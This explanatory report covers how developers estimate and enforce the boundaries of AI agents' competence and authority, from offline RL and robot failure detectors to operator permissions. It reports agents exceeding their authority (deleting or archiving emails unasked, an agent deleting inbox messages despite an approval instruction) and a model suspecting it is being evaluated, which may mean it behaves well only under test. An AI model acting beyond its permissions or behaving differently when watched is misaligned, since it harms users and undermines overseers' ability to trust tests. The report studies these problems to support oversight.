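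A developer can avoid assuming that steps are independent by testing whole tasks. If 59 independent 100-step tasks all stay inside the region where the model is competent, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such tasks leave it. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is at most about 0.05% per step would take about 5,800 independent steps, which is nearly the same amount of work, and successive steps of one task are rarely independent.

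### Support constraints in learning from logs

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from logs of past decisions without trying any actions itself. The algorithm estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, meaning the total reward expected to follow, and favours actions with high estimates. *LASER* (2026) explains that estimates for actions missing from the logs can be far too high, which may lead the algorithm to favour those actions.

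For example, suppose the best logged action has a value of 7 and the algorithm estimates it accurately. Ten unlogged actions each have a true value of 5, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.1 on average, so the algorithm will usually choose an action worth only 5.

A support constraint prevents this by allowing only actions that the logged policy sometimes takes in the same situation:

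π(a | s) > 0 only if π_log(a | s) > 0

Other methods keep the new policy's probabilities close to the logged ones, which is more like using a density level set. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this can keep an agent making common but poor choices. If drivers in a warehouse's logs took a slow route 98% of the time and a fast one 2% of the time, a policy kept close to the logs would mostly take the slow route, while the support constraint would allow the fast route every time.

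*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the support constraint as generally considered the least restrictive option, because the logs provide no reliable way to judge actions outside the support. The logs also record rewards, so the algorithm can avoid actions that are common but bad, which a boundary drawn from inputs alone can't be used to rule out.

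However, the constraint applies to each step separately. An agent that takes the 2% option ten times in a row stays within the support at every step, but the logged policy would produce that sequence with a probability of about 10^−17. If ten such choices together cause a problem that one does not, such as a traffic jam on the fast route, the logs will almost certainly contain no example of it.

### Robots that stop or ask for help

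A robot can also use an estimated boundary of its competence while it works. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes failure detectors for robot arms trained by imitation, built using only successful runs. The most consistent detector was a density estimator, a network that turns familiar observations into values resembling random noise. Values much larger than ordinary noise indicate an unfamiliar situation.

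Conformal prediction on further successful runs was used to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task. These thresholds limit the share of successful runs of the same kind that trigger an alarm at any point. Covering the whole run is important because false alarms accumulate. A monitor with an independent 5% false-alarm rate at each step would interrupt more than 99% of successful 100-step tasks.

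Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector in each case scored about 76% on average in simulation and 74% on real robots folding towels and cleaning up spills. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a developer would have to choose a detector before seeing the results. The best detectors usually flagged failures before a successful run would have ended.

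A detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% can still raise mostly false alarms. If 5% of runs fail, and the detector catches 76% of failures but wrongly flags 24% of successes, about one alarm in seven is correct.

The detectors also had trouble with some changes in the surroundings, though moving a simulated camera by 10 cm did little harm. The real robots had trained on white and grey towels. When they had to clean with a green one, or fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, most detectors did worse with their original thresholds, and in some cases they flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting helped, but someone has to collect those runs first.

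*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should consult a person. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo calculates a cut-off from labelled scenarios (400 in the experiments). If exactly one step is above the cut-off, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, both options might be above the cut-off, so the robot would ask which bowl to use.

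For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treats each whole task as one example and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. The guarantee therefore covers the complete plan. The table compares KnowNo with a robot that always carries out the model's first choice.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
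| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the sorting task, the model's plan was right 41% of the time without help, yet KnowNo asked a question in 92% of trials. At least a third of the trials therefore probably included an unnecessary question. The guarantee also covers only the plan, so failures of the robot's arm or camera brought its completion rate on kitchen tasks below the 85% target. For the guarantee to hold, the person must answer correctly and new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

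KnowNo decides when a robot should ask for help by using labelled scenarios and the model's confidence, not distance to the training data. When Ren and colleagues replaced the model with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were less useful, 87% of plans were still correct because the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

### How operators limit language-model agents

Operators of language-model agents mostly set scope with rules. The table illustrates the usual kinds of limit with an invented agent that handles disputed card payments for a bank.

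| Limit | Example | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Case database and email, but no payment system | The agent has no credentials for other systems |
| Data | Open disputes only | The database returns no other records |
| Actions | May block a card, may not move money | Software checks each request against a list |
| Task length | At most 50 steps | The software running the agent stops it |
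| Approval | A person approves every message to a customer | The agent pauses until someone decides |

Government guidance takes a similar approach. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's IMDA, has a section on defining agents' limits and permissions. The first of ten principles for agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is least privilege, or giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

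Approval points work only if reviewers pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) advises checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An operator can also insert harmless but incorrect proposals, which software blocks before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

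### Proposals for an agent's operating domain

Hsu and colleagues want financial firms to describe every agent in the same form:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the level of autonomy, from agents that cannot act to agents that act without real-time approval. O is the operational design domain, including the use case, customers, data and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and C is the set of controls. Actions fall into twelve classes, based largely on how hard they are to undo, from reading data to moving funds, changing access rights and creating further agents.

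The firm then claims that the agent is reliable within this boundary. The firm can support this claim with documents alone, with its own tests or with tests by an independent assessor. The claim no longer holds if the agent leaves the boundary, and a new model or tool can also invalidate it.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* adds an "autonomy envelope" that changes with conditions. The envelope sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and actions, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If a sensor fails, for instance, the operator's software could shorten the run or remove some tools. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) also favours adjusting an agent's scope as its performance and people's trust in it develop.

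How to define the domain is less settled. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on checking language models' reasoning, argues that a domain must be a rule one can apply to an input in advance, not a description of past successes. "Polynomial equations of degree four or less" qualifies, because software can check the degree before anyone attempts a solution. A density threshold can also be applied in advance, but nobody can tell from the number alone which kinds of task it admits.

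None of these proposals is a tested system. Hsu and colleagues' working draft explains how firms could run tests, and the three-layer architecture is a sketch with acknowledged open problems, including how to estimate probabilities from dependent steps. Some components have been tested, including KnowNo and AgentSpec. AgentSpec, which the three-layer paper cites, is a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. It prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with code agents.

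### Permission and competence

An agent can be good at something it has no permission to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. Its choices are sensible and the user loses nothing important, but the agent has still exceeded its authority. An operator can also permit an action that the agent does badly.

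To measure how often agents overstep, Zhang and colleagues turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed actions that would exceed the user's instructions. The test environment did not block these actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of software for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs.

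The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations and did not correlate with how often the agents completed their tasks. Increasing the reasoning effort only lowered it from 19.3% to 19.1%. In matched tests, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were hidden in the material (17.6%).

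These tasks came from situations where agents had already overstepped, so 19.2% does not estimate the rate in everyday use. Even for these tasks, the true rate could be higher, because the judges looked only for the listed actions. *SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate, 19.51%, on harmless coding tasks designed to provoke unauthorised actions.

Agents may overstep less if they consult the user. Those that did so before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. It could still partly reflect the tasks, if some make it more obvious that the agent should ask. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern among coding products, where permissive ones took more unrequested actions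 than one that asks before continuing.

The wording of a prompt can also make a large difference. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave the coding agent Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. The agent went beyond its scope 17.1% of the time without the statement and never with it. Someone who tested only prompts with the statement would have measured a rate of zero, even if most users never write one. The two versions of each prompt were otherwise the same, so a boundary based on prompt similarity would probably include both.

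### Task length as a boundary

Task length is simple to limit, and agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks. The evaluator METR measures task length by how long a skilled human would take, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

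A limit based on old tests can therefore soon become much too strict. The tests also need longer tasks as agents improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, and requiring a higher rate shortens the tasks an agent can be given. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length, and extending the curve through those two points gives about 3 minutes at 95% and 9 seconds at 99%.

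Such an extrapolation is too rough to set a limit, but it shows how weakly task length separates success from failure. The same curve gives a 23% success rate on tasks of 145 hours. A one-hour limit would block many tasks the agent could complete and allow some short ones it would fail.

Task length is also a poor way to compare different kinds of work. Reid and colleagues note that agents do particularly well in software engineering because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work, and in long-term planning there may be no correct answer to compare it with. An hour of legal work may therefore be much riskier to delegate than an hour of programming.

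### Forecasting rare failures

Even a small failure rate matters for an agent that handles millions of tasks, and a test of a few thousand tasks may contain no failures. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such failures. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces a given harmful behaviour. This probability can be too small to detect by running the prompt a few times. They then study how the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

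Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million (10^−8) chance of causing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has halved, and on the kind of curve that Jones and colleagues fit, it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts would therefore have a 1% chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about a 10% chance. An operator who expects 100,000 prompts would have reason to act before deployment, even if the 1,000 tests showed no failures.

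The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test used. This can make a small test much more useful, but only if the deployed prompts come from the same distribution and the curve keeps its shape. The forecasts estimate how bad the worst prompts will be but don't identify a region that contains them.

### When a test does not carry over

A test can also mislead when it closely resembles the real task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw to sort email. It behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, but when she connected it to her real inbox and told it not to act without her approval, it began deleting messages. The real inbox was much larger, and the software appears to have lost the instruction when it compressed the history to fit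 the model's working memory. A monitor that checked individual emails would have found nothing unusual.

The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In a December 2026 report, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to interpret.

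As with the held-out inputs, if an agent passes 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided that it behaves the same way in use. But suppose it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 960 of the 1,000 cases. Then only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and we can only be 95% confident that its failure rate in such cases is below about 7%.

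More tests with the same telltale signs would not help, because the relevant condition may change only after deployment, like the hidden switch in the straight-line example. A signal such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy folder may be too small to affect a distance score, even if it changes the model's behaviour. Tests built from real tasks would contain fewer such signals, and operators can keep checking a sample of the agent's work after deployment.

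### What a boundary estimated from data can contribute

A familiarity score can help an operator decide which tasks a person should review. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and reviewers have time for 50. With conformal prediction, the operator can set a threshold that flags at most about 5% of tasks, as long as the distribution of tasks stays the same. If 20% of flagged tasks fail and 2% of the others do, the reviewers see 10 of the day's 29 failures, compared with one or two if they chose 50 tasks at random.

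The gain disappears if unfamiliar tasks fail no more often than familiar ones, as nearly happened with the input monitors on the runway detector. The operator therefore has to check some unflagged tasks too and compare the failure rates. A sudden rise in the number of flagged tasks suggests that the agent's work has changed since the tests.

Flagged tasks can also show where new tests are needed. If the bank's agent starts to receive disputes in a new language, the boundary might flag them before anyone has decided whether the agent should handle them. The bank can send these disputes to staff while it tests the agent on similar ones. A 1% limit on the failure rate would again require 299 independent successes. The evidence for extending the validated region comes from these labelled tests, not from the boundary.

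An estimate of where a model is competent cannot give an agent authority. A bank's logs may contain thousands of refunds that experienced employees approved, so approving a refund is well within the support of the data, and an agent trained on those logs might do it accurately. The agent still has no permission to approve refunds unless someone responsible for them grants it. If the bank withdraws that permission, the next dispute may look exactly like the last one, with nothing in it to show the change.

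Developers can have the software use the familiarity score only to add restrictions. An unfamiliar history can trigger a question, a review or a stop, while a familiar one leaves the existing permissions unchanged.
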